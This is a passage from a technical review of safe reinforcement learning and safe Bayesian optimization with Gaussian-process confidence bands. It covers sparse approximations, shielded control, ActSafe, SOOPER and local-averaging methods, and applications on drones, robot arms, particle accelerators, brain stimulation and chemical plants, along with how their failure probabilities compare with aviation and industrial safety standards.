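Fitting an exact GP to n readings requires solving a system of n equations, which takes work proportional to n³. A robot that takes 1,000 steps per episode produces 100,000 readings in 100 episodes. Fitting that many takes a million times as much work as fitting 1,000, and the kernel matrix has ten billion entries.

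A sparse GP reduces the computation by summarizing the data with M inducing points, a smaller set of inputs at which it estimates the function. The computation then grows as nM², so 500 inducing points would reduce it by a factor of 40,000 in this example. The prediction at any other input is a weighted sum of M kernel functions, each centred on one inducing point.

The proof of the confidence band does not automatically cover a sparse GP approximation. Its first step bounds the error by Bσ(x), using the weights that an exact posterior gives to the readings. A sparse GP uses different weights, and its standard deviation may not account for the resulting error.

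Suppose one reading at x = 0 is −0.5, which is unsafe, and ten readings at x = 2 are all 1. The exact GP estimates f(0) as −0.49. A standard sparse GP with a single inducing point at x = 0 estimates it as 0.72, with a standard deviation of 0.09, because it has to fit all eleven readings with one bump centred on zero, and the ten high readings pull that bump up. With β = 5, x = 0 would pass the safety check even though the reading there was well below the threshold. A second inducing point at x = 2 would correct the error, but the first model's standard deviation doesn't show that one is missing.

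The guarantee can be recovered if the approximation error has a known limit. Suppose the sparse mean μₛ differs from the exact mean by at most a at every input, and the sparse standard deviation σₛ differs from the exact one by at most b. If the exact band holds, then

|f(x) − μₛ(x)| ≤ β(σₛ(x) + b) + a

In the running example, a = 0.05 and b = 0.02 would lower the bound at the seed from 0.52 to 0.38. The trigonometric-features method widens its band in a similar way. The multiplier β scales up any error in the standard deviation, so the band must widen by several times that error.

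Goodall's implementation uses an exact GP with 1,000 stored transitions by default, but it also offers two kinds of sparse GP. The calibration lemma Goodall cites applies to the exact posterior and does not bound the error from inducing points, so a user who switches to a sparse model needs a further argument before applying the paper's theorem.

### The Hopper test

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forward without falling. It has 11 state variables and three motor commands, so a GP model of its dynamics has 14 inputs. In tests at the end of training, Goodall's shielded agent completed every episode without a violation.

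The shield classified nearly every state as unrecoverable, and the backup policy acted at every step, so the learned policy had no part in this result. The robot gets one point for each step it stays upright and a bonus for moving forward. The shielded agent scored exactly 1,000 in 1,000 steps, so under the backup policy it stayed upright but made no forward progress. The two comparison methods that use exact dynamics, MPS and DMPS, got the same score. CPO averaged 1,005, but only 97.6% of its episodes were safe.

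The main reason was that the backup policy's invariant region was extremely small compared with the states that a hopping robot passes through. Goodall calculated the backup policy from a linear approximation of the dynamics near one upright posture. The search for the region started with a small ellipsoid, repeatedly doubled its size parameter, and simulated 256 trajectories each time to check whether any left it. The search stopped after three successful expansions. The robot must also leave its balanced posture on every hop, so a controller that holds one posture is a poor starting point.

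The shape of the region may also have contributed. Goodall converted the ellipsoid to a box inside it, which excludes a larger share of the ellipsoid's volume in higher dimensions. The largest square inside a circle covers 64% of its area, while the largest cube inside an 11-dimensional ball fills only 0.2% of its volume.

The test does not confirm the theoretical safety bound of 0.90 for this task. The theorem requires a region that the backup policy never leaves, and 256 successful simulations show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1.2% of trajectories leave it. Goodall also left out disturbances because the problem was already complex. Because the learned policy never acted, the test did not show whether the GP could identify a safe learned action. The shield did fail safely, keeping the robot upright when it could not certify the learned policy's actions.

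Goodall similarly concludes that the shield's usefulness depends on the backup controller and the size of its verified region, and suggests learning better backup controllers. This would also move much of the safety problem from the GP to the backup policy.

### Methods that replace or supplement the Gaussian process

As and colleagues keep the GP for small tasks but use neural networks for large ones. Wendl and colleagues prove their theorem for a model with known error bounds but use neural networks in their experiments. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the GP entirely with a simpler estimator. The table compares the theorems' guarantees with the experimental results.

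| Method and model tested | Guarantee proved for that model | Violations reported |
|---|---|---|
| As and colleagues, GP | Expected cost within budget in every episode, with high probability | None in ten episodes on each of two tasks |
| As and colleagues, neural networks | None | Budget exceeded once in three sparse-reward tasks, after an unprotected warm-up |
| Wendl and colleagues, neural networks | None | Average cost within budget on five simulated tasks and a real car |
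| Murali and colleagues, local averaging | Every visited state safe, with high probability | None in two tests |

ActSafe, a method by As and colleagues, keeps a set of all the dynamics functions that fit inside the band. A policy counts as safe if its expected cost stays within the budget under every function in the set. ActSafe first runs the safe policy that visits the most uncertain states, which narrows the band and allows more policies to count as safe. It then switches to maximizing reward.

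The safety guarantee applies from the first episode, but the guarantee of learning a good policy applies only much later. The number of episodes it requires includes a factor of T⁶, where T is the number of steps per episode. For 100 steps, this factor is 10¹². The number of episodes must also grow faster than γβ⁴, which is roughly γ³. With a Matérn kernel, the known growth rates ensure this only if ν is larger than the number of state and action inputs. A pole on a cart has five, so the usual ν = 5/2 is not enough. The safety guarantee still holds, but the agent may not learn anything useful in a realistic time.

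With GP models, ActSafe stayed within the limits while learning about a speed-limited pendulum and a position-limited cart. A version that used only the GP's mean and an exploration method that ignored safety were both unsafe. The comparison supports accounting for model uncertainty. It does not test the theorem, because the implementation replaced the worst function in the set with the worst of a limited number of sampled trajectories, and drew a new value at every step instead of following one function.

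For navigation from camera images, As and colleagues replaced the GP with a group of neural networks, and σ with the disagreement among the networks' predictions. They set the size of the uncertainty penalty by hand. The agent first collected data for 200,000 steps without enforcing safety, because an untrained network's uncertainty estimates are unreliable. It incurred much less safety cost than the comparison methods, and in three tasks with sparse rewards it exceeded the constraint only once, in the GoToGoal task.

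That single violation is a breach of the cost budget, and it does not show how many collisions occurred. The budget allows an average cost of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, and one unit of cost is typically one step inside a hazard or in contact with an obstacle. A full training run has five million steps, so an agent that always stayed within its budget after the warm-up could still accumulate a cost of 120,000 in that period. This may be acceptable for a robot that brushes against soft obstacles.

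SOOPER, a method from Wendl and colleagues, avoids the unprotected warm-up by starting with a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on existing data. It works much like a shield that limits the total amount of constraint violation.

1. Add up the cost so far in the episode.
2. Predict the future cost of taking the new action and then following the cautious policy, with a penalty for model uncertainty.
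3. If the total is below the budget, take the new action. Otherwise, switch to the cautious policy.

For example, with a cost budget of 25, an agent that has accumulated a cost of 10 may try an action if the pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost is 12, but not if it is 16. (This example ignores the theorem's discounting of later costs.) Training episodes in the agent's learned model end wherever the cautious policy would take over, so the agent learns to avoid those situations.

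The theorem limits the expected discounted cost of each episode, with probability at least 1 − δ. It requires a known norm bound, known Lipschitz constants, a calibrated model and a cautious policy that is safe under every initially plausible model. The proof also requires a large penalty for model uncertainty. With a discount factor of 0.99, four state variables, β = 5, a disturbance of standard deviation 0.1 and a maximum cost of 1 per step, the method has to multiply the model's uncertainty by 14,850, so an uncertainty of 0.001 at a single step would add almost 15 to the predicted cost.

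SOOPER stayed within its average cost limits on all five simulated tasks, although the cautious policies came from simulators with different dynamics. It also did so when commands, which range from −1 to 1, had random errors of up to 0.25. On a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands per second, it roughly doubled the initial policy's reward over five training runs, again without exceeding the average limit. These are the strongest hardware results among the three scaling methods. But the simulated figures are averages over 128 trajectories, and Wendl and colleagues do not count individual collisions. They leave high-probability constraints on particular states to future work.

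Murali and colleagues do guarantee the safety of every state, but for a much simpler problem. Their agent moves on a map with a finite number of cells and knows exactly where each action leads. It only has to learn the safety value and reward of each cell from noisy readings. It estimates a cell's safety value by averaging the readings taken within a distance ρ of that cell. If L is a valid Lipschitz constant, the true values behind those readings are all within Lρ of the cell's own value. The error is therefore at most Lρ plus a noise term that shrinks as readings accumulate. The proof uses a union bound over all cells and does not require an RKHS norm or a kernel matrix.

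In a test with data from Mars, the safety value was minus the tangent of the slope. Slopes steeper than 29 degrees were unsafe, so the threshold was −0.55. With the published settings, one reading has an error limit of 0.35, and ten readings at the same place reduce it to 0.15. More readings cannot reduce it below Lρ = 0.08. On level ground, a single reading of 0 therefore gives a lower bound of −0.35, which certifies the surroundings up to 2.5 units away. The agent must also be able to reach a new cell through certified cells and return from it.

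Murali and colleagues' method finished exploring the Mars map in 0.79 seconds with no violations, while a GP method took 10.7 seconds and had one. On an artificial map, neither method had any. A difference of one violation is too small to show that the new method is safer, particularly since they set the GP method's band multiplier by hand. They also report that their method certified 1,979 safe cells compared with 674, but this threefold increase is unreliable because the map they describe has only 1,600 cells, a sixth of them unsafe.

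The time per update does not grow with the number of readings, so large amounts of data are manageable, but high dimension is still a problem. Going from 1,600 cells to 10²² would only about double the noise term, because the union bound enters through a logarithm, but no computer could store the cells and no agent could visit enough of them. Cliffs also remain dangerous, because the guarantee holds only if the real terrain never changes more steeply than the assumed Lipschitz constant. The Mars test set this constant to 0.08, the same value used for the artificial map.

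## Using these methods where failure is costly

A constraint violation that is harmless in simulation can wreck a machine or injure someone on real equipment. Engineers who use these methods on hardware have seldom relied on the confidence band alone.

### What a violation means in practice

Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small consumer quadrotor, in a room with overhead motion-capture cameras. Violating a constraint could mean a crash. They set β to 2 and chose the GP's length-scales by judgment before each experiment, but the choice of constraint mattered more. In one experiment the drone had to move one metre as fast as possible, and the only safety constraint was a minimum tracking performance. The algorithm moved toward aggressive controllers, which amplified the measurement noise, and the drone crashed badly. The GP could have predicted tracking performance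 correctly, because good tracking did not rule out a crash. The researchers then limited the drone's angular velocity to 0.5 radians per second, since rapid rocking is a warning sign. With this limit, the algorithm stopped expanding its safe set before it reached unsafe settings.

For robot arms, a violation usually means a collision. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* tuned its arm only in simulation. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) used a simulated and a real Franka arm with seven joints, which had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. The paper compares SafeOpt with CoLSafe, an algorithm that replaces the GP with local averaging and relies on a Lipschitz constant, set to 1.75. The controller makes the arm behave like a spring, so it yields somewhat on contact. Failure is even less serious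 on the Furuta pendulum, where the rod falls over if a trial goes wrong. Tokmak and colleagues tuned the pendulum again in 2026, over 20 trials, with their method based on sampled functions.

*Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed account of using these methods on industrial-scale hardware. It covers two machines at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. One, HIPA, produces a proton beam with an average power of 1.3 megawatts. If too much of the beam strays, a separate protection system shuts it off, so a violation usually causes downtime, though damage is possible.

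Kirschner and colleagues set β to only 1 but added other precautions. Where a loss monitor had a warning limit, they used this limit as the constraint instead of the higher shutdown limit, and they kept the upper end of the band 10% below the warning limit. The preferred version of their algorithm changed the settings by at most 10% of the allowed range at a time. They ran the first tests at about a twentieth of the production current.

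In a low-current test with five magnets to adjust, no method with safety constraints crossed a limit, while two methods without them shut the beam down, at steps 12 and 19. At full current, with 16 magnets, one safe variant caused a shutdown. This test used an earlier configuration, which had no 10% margin and combined all 224 loss signals into one constraint by taking their maximum. Kirschner and colleagues suspect that the maximum was not smooth enough for the GP, or that noise pushed a monitor over its limit. Another safe variant completed the same test twice without a shutdown.

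Deep brain stimulation sends current through electrodes implanted in the brain. Clinicians find each patient's settings by slow trial and error, as Louie, Petrucci and colleagues (2021) describe in *Semi-automated approaches to optimize deep brain stimulation parameters in Parkinson's disease*. For psychiatric disorders, weeks can pass between changes to the settings, and clinicians rely on patients' noisy reports of how they feel, according to Nagrale, Yousefi and colleagues (2023) in *In silico development and validation of Bayesian methods*. A faster method would help, but violating a safety constraint could severely harm the patient. According to *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, slightly too much current in the wrong place can start a seizure or disturb movement and thinking, and sensitivity differs between patients.

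In that paper's simulations, ordinary Bayesian optimization also tested the edges of the parameter range too often when the treatment's effect was small, as it is in most neurological and psychiatric applications. It did so because the GP's uncertainty was too high there. If one edge is the strongest current, those tests carry the most risk for the patient.

*Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement* tuned the stimulation strength live in six rats, and in every rat the algorithm settled on a strength that shortened reaction times. The GP modelled only reaction time, so it could not predict side effects. Results from simulations and six rats are not enough to choose β or a current limit for patients.

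In a chemical plant, a violation might mean that a reactor exceeds its critical temperature. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2021) trains a controller for a simulated bioprocess, using a GP as the process model. The constraint limits the probability of any violation during a whole batch. The method tightens each limit according to the GP's uncertainty, then uses Bayesian optimization to choose how much to tighten. The safety margin therefore comes from simulated performance, not from a theorem about the GP's uncertainty band. The constraints held in simulation even when the model differed from the process, but a real plant would also need relief valves and an automatic shutdown.

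### Required failure rates and their units

The failure probabilities in papers on these methods look large beside those in regulated industries, but the units differ.

| Requirement or setting | Probability or rate | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| δ in typical papers | 0.1 to 0.001 | One learning run |
| Goodall's default risk | 0.0001 | One control step |
| Airliner system, hazardous failure | At most about 10⁻⁷ | One flight hour |
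| Airliner system, catastrophic failure | At most about 10⁻⁹ | One flight hour |
| Industrial safety function in frequent use, level 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | One hour |
| Industrial safety function in rare use, level 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | One demand |

The aviation figures come from AMC 25.1309, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on certifying the systems of large aeroplanes. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives 0.09 expected catastrophes from one type of failure. The industrial figures come from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, which defines four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the strictest.

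To compare a per-step risk with an hourly rate, an engineer has to know how many steps the machine takes per hour. At 50 steps per second, a risk of 0.0001 per step allows up to 18 expected violations per hour. A rate of 10⁻⁷ violations per hour would require a per-step risk of about 6 × 10⁻¹³.

Converting δ to an hourly rate is harder because a band holds or fails for a whole run. For a learning run of 15 minutes, δ = 0.01 amounts to 0.04 failed bands per hour of learning. If the machine then uses the learned controller for 10,000 hours, averaging 0.01 over that time gives a misleadingly low 10⁻⁶ per hour, because most of the risk may fall in the 15 minutes of learning or on the few machines that finish learning with an unsafe controller.

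The last row of the table applies to a protective function, such as an emergency valve, that the plant needs no more than once a year. It resembles a typical δ but measures something different. If a plant needs the valve once in ten years and the valve fails one time in 1,000, the hazard occurs about once in 10,000 years. A learning algorithm is not a protective function, and by trying new settings it may create the situations in which the plant needs one.

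These numerical targets also deal mainly with random component failures. A wrong norm bound is a design error, present from the start, and it affects every machine that uses the bound. Both industries control design errors mainly through requirements on how engineers specify, build and check a system. European aviation rules also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is, so a system that relied on a confidence band alone would not comply.

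### What a safety claim has to state

Whether a high-probability safety guarantee is adequate depends on how it defines "safe". *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy on existing data, then uses GPs to adjust the policy's targets for reward and cost on the real system. The paper proves that the method is safe with high probability from learning to operation, where "safe" means that the expected total cost of an episode stays below a threshold. A single episode can still be far worse, so this is the wrong guarantee where one bad episode can injure someone, however small δ is.

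A hypothetical robot arm shows what a complete claim involves. The arm works inside a fence and presses a polishing tool against glass panels, which crack if the force exceeds 100 newtons. An engineer uses SafeOpt to tune two of its controller gains over 40 trials, each a single 20-second press. The peak force varies between presses even with the same gains, because the panels sit in slightly different positions. The engineer therefore requires the average peak force at each setting to be at most 80 newtons, which leaves 20 newtons for the variation.

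This variation is a real difference in force, not sensor error, so it counts toward ε. If it is sub-Gaussian with a scale of 4 newtons, the probability that a press exceeds its average by 20 newtons or more is at most

exp(−20² / (2 · 4²)) = 0.0000037

Over 40 presses, the union bound gives ε = 0.00015. With δ = 0.01 for the confidence band, the total risk is at most 0.01015. If every assumption in the table holds, the engineer can claim at least a 98.9% probability that the force stays below 100 newtons throughout the 40 trials on this arm with this tool and type of panel.

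| Assumption | Possible evidence | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The average peak force has an RKHS norm of at most B | Simulations with many arm and panel stiffnesses | The band may be wrong in most runs, whatever δ is |
| Readings, including sensor error, scatter with a scale of at most 5 newtons | Repeated presses at the seed, and calibration with known weights | The band is too narrow |
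| The force itself varies with a scale of at most 4 newtons | Repeated presses at several certified settings | ε is too small |
| The seed is safe | Presses against a metal dummy as stiff as the glass | The first trial may crack a panel |
| The arm, tool and panels do not change | A return to the seed every ten trials | Old readings make the band wrong |
| The software calculates the band correctly | An independent check on examples with known answers | δ has no meaning |

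The evidence for the norm bound B is the weakest. An engineer can estimate B from simulations, but the real force may have a sharp feature that the simulator lacks. If the engineer cannot justify B, there is no basis for the 98.9% figure.

Adding a separate force switch that stops the arm lets the engineer make a second safety claim. If the switch fails 0.1% of the times it is needed, and its failures are independent of the GP's errors, the risk of a cracked panel is about 0.00001 per run when every assumption holds. If B is wrong, the arm may exceed the limit in almost every run, so the engineer can count only on the switch. The risk is then at most 0.001 per run, provided the run ends the first time the switch acts. If the run continued and needed the switch in all 40 trials, the bound would rise to 0.04.

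Stating both figures shows how much of the safety depends on the GP. For a glass panel, even the higher figure is probably acceptable. If a person could reach inside the fence, the engineer would need a force limit and a way to detect people, both meeting the standards for industrial robots, whatever the GP predicts.

### Protections that work when the GP is wrong

A backup policy can interrupt a trial before a violation happens. *GoSafe* (2021) extends SafeOpt by monitoring the state during the trial and switching to a backup policy when the state leaves the region from which that policy is known to be safe. This lets the algorithm test settings that SafeOpt can never reach because unsafe ones lie in between. But the switch has to happen while recovery is still possible, since an arm that is already moving too fast will hit the glass under either policy. The evidence that the backup policy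 is safe must also come from somewhere other than the GP, or one modelling error could make both the GP's safety predictions and the backup fail.

A hard limit in hardware doesn't need a prediction, but it takes time to act. If the force switch trips at 90 newtons and the arm stops pushing 10 milliseconds later, the peak force depends on the arm's speed. With a contact stiffness of 20 newtons per millimetre, an arm moving at 25 millimetres per second reaches 95 newtons and the panel doesn't crack, but an arm moving at 250 millimetres per second reaches 140 newtons and cracks it. The switch therefore needs a separate speed limit. The switch would also stop some harmless trials, since a setting with an average peak of 80 newtons could exceed 90 in up to 4% of presses.

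A hard limit can also prevent the algorithm from getting data about a failure. At HIPA, the protection system stopped the beam before the computer had recorded the loss that triggered the shutdown. If the algorithm discards such a trial, the GP gets no data from it, and the algorithm may propose the same setting again. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* describes several remedies. An engineer can enter a fixed penalty for the failed trial, but a large penalty creates an artificial jump that a GP fits badly. Other methods insert a pessimistic value from the GP's predictions, or train a separate model to predict which settings will fail.

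A margin on the threshold protects against small errors, and against noise in a constraint whose average is acceptable. For HIPA, the upper end of the band had to lie at least 0.1 below the limit, on a scale where the limit is 0 and zero loss is −1. With β = 1, a setting that only just passes is 1 + 0.1/σ standard deviations from the limit. If σ is 0.05, that is 3 standard deviations and, assuming a normal distribution, a 0.1% chance that the average loss is too high. If σ is 0.5, it is 1.2 standard deviations and a 12% chance. A fixed margin therefore adds the least protection where the GP is most uncertain. It also does not help when the true function drops suddenly by more than the margin.

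Checking new data against the band can reveal a bad model. Kirschner and colleagues plotted the band and the measurements live so that operators could see when the curve was too smooth for the data. When this happens, they advise more cautious settings. If the model is wrong and no setting passes the check any more, they suggest returning to an earlier safe point and using a shorter length-scale. The original δ does not apply to a run whose model changes in this way.

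Such checks find errors only where the algorithm has already run a trial, and they miss errors that fall within a wide band. After the first measurement in the running example, the GP predicts a reading of 0.874 at x = 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.489. A reading of −0.5 would be far below the safety threshold but only 2.8 standard deviations below the prediction, so a check that raises an alarm at 3 standard deviations would miss it. The engineer therefore needs a separate alarm for readings near or beyond the safety threshold.

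Stopping rules limit how long a bad trial lasts and how many follow it. *Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation* (2026) uses a formula to check whether a candidate controller is stable before trying it. During the trial, a detector ends the test quickly if the motion diverges, which also keeps the bad data out of the optimizer. The formula can be wrong if the real joint differs from the model behind it, and the detector can react only after the motion starts to diverge. Neither would prevent a stable but forceful movement from cracking a panel on first contact. Ending the whole learning run after the first violation prevents only later violations.

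Several protections can fail together if they share a component. If the arm's force sensor reads 20% too low, it shows 80 newtons when the true force is 100. The GP then learns the wrong safety values, the data still fall within its confidence band, and a switch set to trip at 90 newtons on the same sensor would not trip until the true force reached 112.5. A second force estimate, such as one from the current in the arm's motors, would disagree with the sensor and reveal the error.

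### The dispute over heuristic bands

Fiedler and colleagues say hard safety should rest on assumptions with a clear physical meaning, such as LoSBO's Lipschitz constant and noise limit, and not on an RKHS norm bound. They add that practitioners must judge these assumptions case by case. According to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, a related study has since used the Lipschitz approach to tune a car's steering controller.

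According to the same review, heuristic bands are useful in practice because they add caution, even though a hand-picked β often invalidates the guarantee. The review covers 110 studies that used Bayesian optimization to tune real hardware, though many of these did not try to avoid every violation. Wendl and colleagues also describe safe Bayesian optimization as successful in the real world, but say it works only for a few parameters.

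These successes are weaker evidence for a particular β than they appear. Berkenkamp and colleagues used β = 2 with short length-scales on the quadrotor, and found that their settings for the nonlinear controller were more cautious than the drone required. Kirschner and colleagues used β = 1 with a margin and warning limits. In both cases the other settings may have compensated for a small multiplier, so the same β could fail on another machine. The review also mentions a study that attributed its safety violations to badly chosen GP parameters. The number of unpublished attempts that ended in a crash is unknown.

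Part of the disagreement is about what the band is for. At HIPA, the band kept shutdowns rare and a separate system protected the machine. A heuristic band suits that role because an error only means losing some beam time. It also suits a pendulum or a small drone in an empty room, if there are few parameters and an operator can stop the test. In these cases, the engineer should report the number of violations and the number of runs, not a δ that the chosen β does not support.

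The strict view is right for brain stimulation, for an arm that works next to people, and for any irreplaceable machine with no other protection that acts in time. In these cases the first violation may do irreversible harm, so a good record on other machines is not enough. The algorithm should not explore a range unless the engineer can justify a Lipschitz constant or some other checkable limit over all of it. It could still search in simulation and leave each change on the real system to an expert, but the expert would need independent grounds for calling the change safe.

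Other applications don't need every trial to be safe. The review distinguishes safe Bayesian optimization from constrained Bayesian optimization, which requires only the final setting to satisfy the limits. Engineers have used constrained methods to tune a computer-controlled machine tool and a four-legged robot. Two other kinds of method fall between these: those with a failure budget, which allow a fixed number of violations, and the conformal method, which limits the rate of violations. They suit applications where the harm from each failure is known and tolerable. A workshop that can accept three cracked glass panels could give the algorithm a budget of three, but it would still need the force switch if a fourth crack could injure someone.
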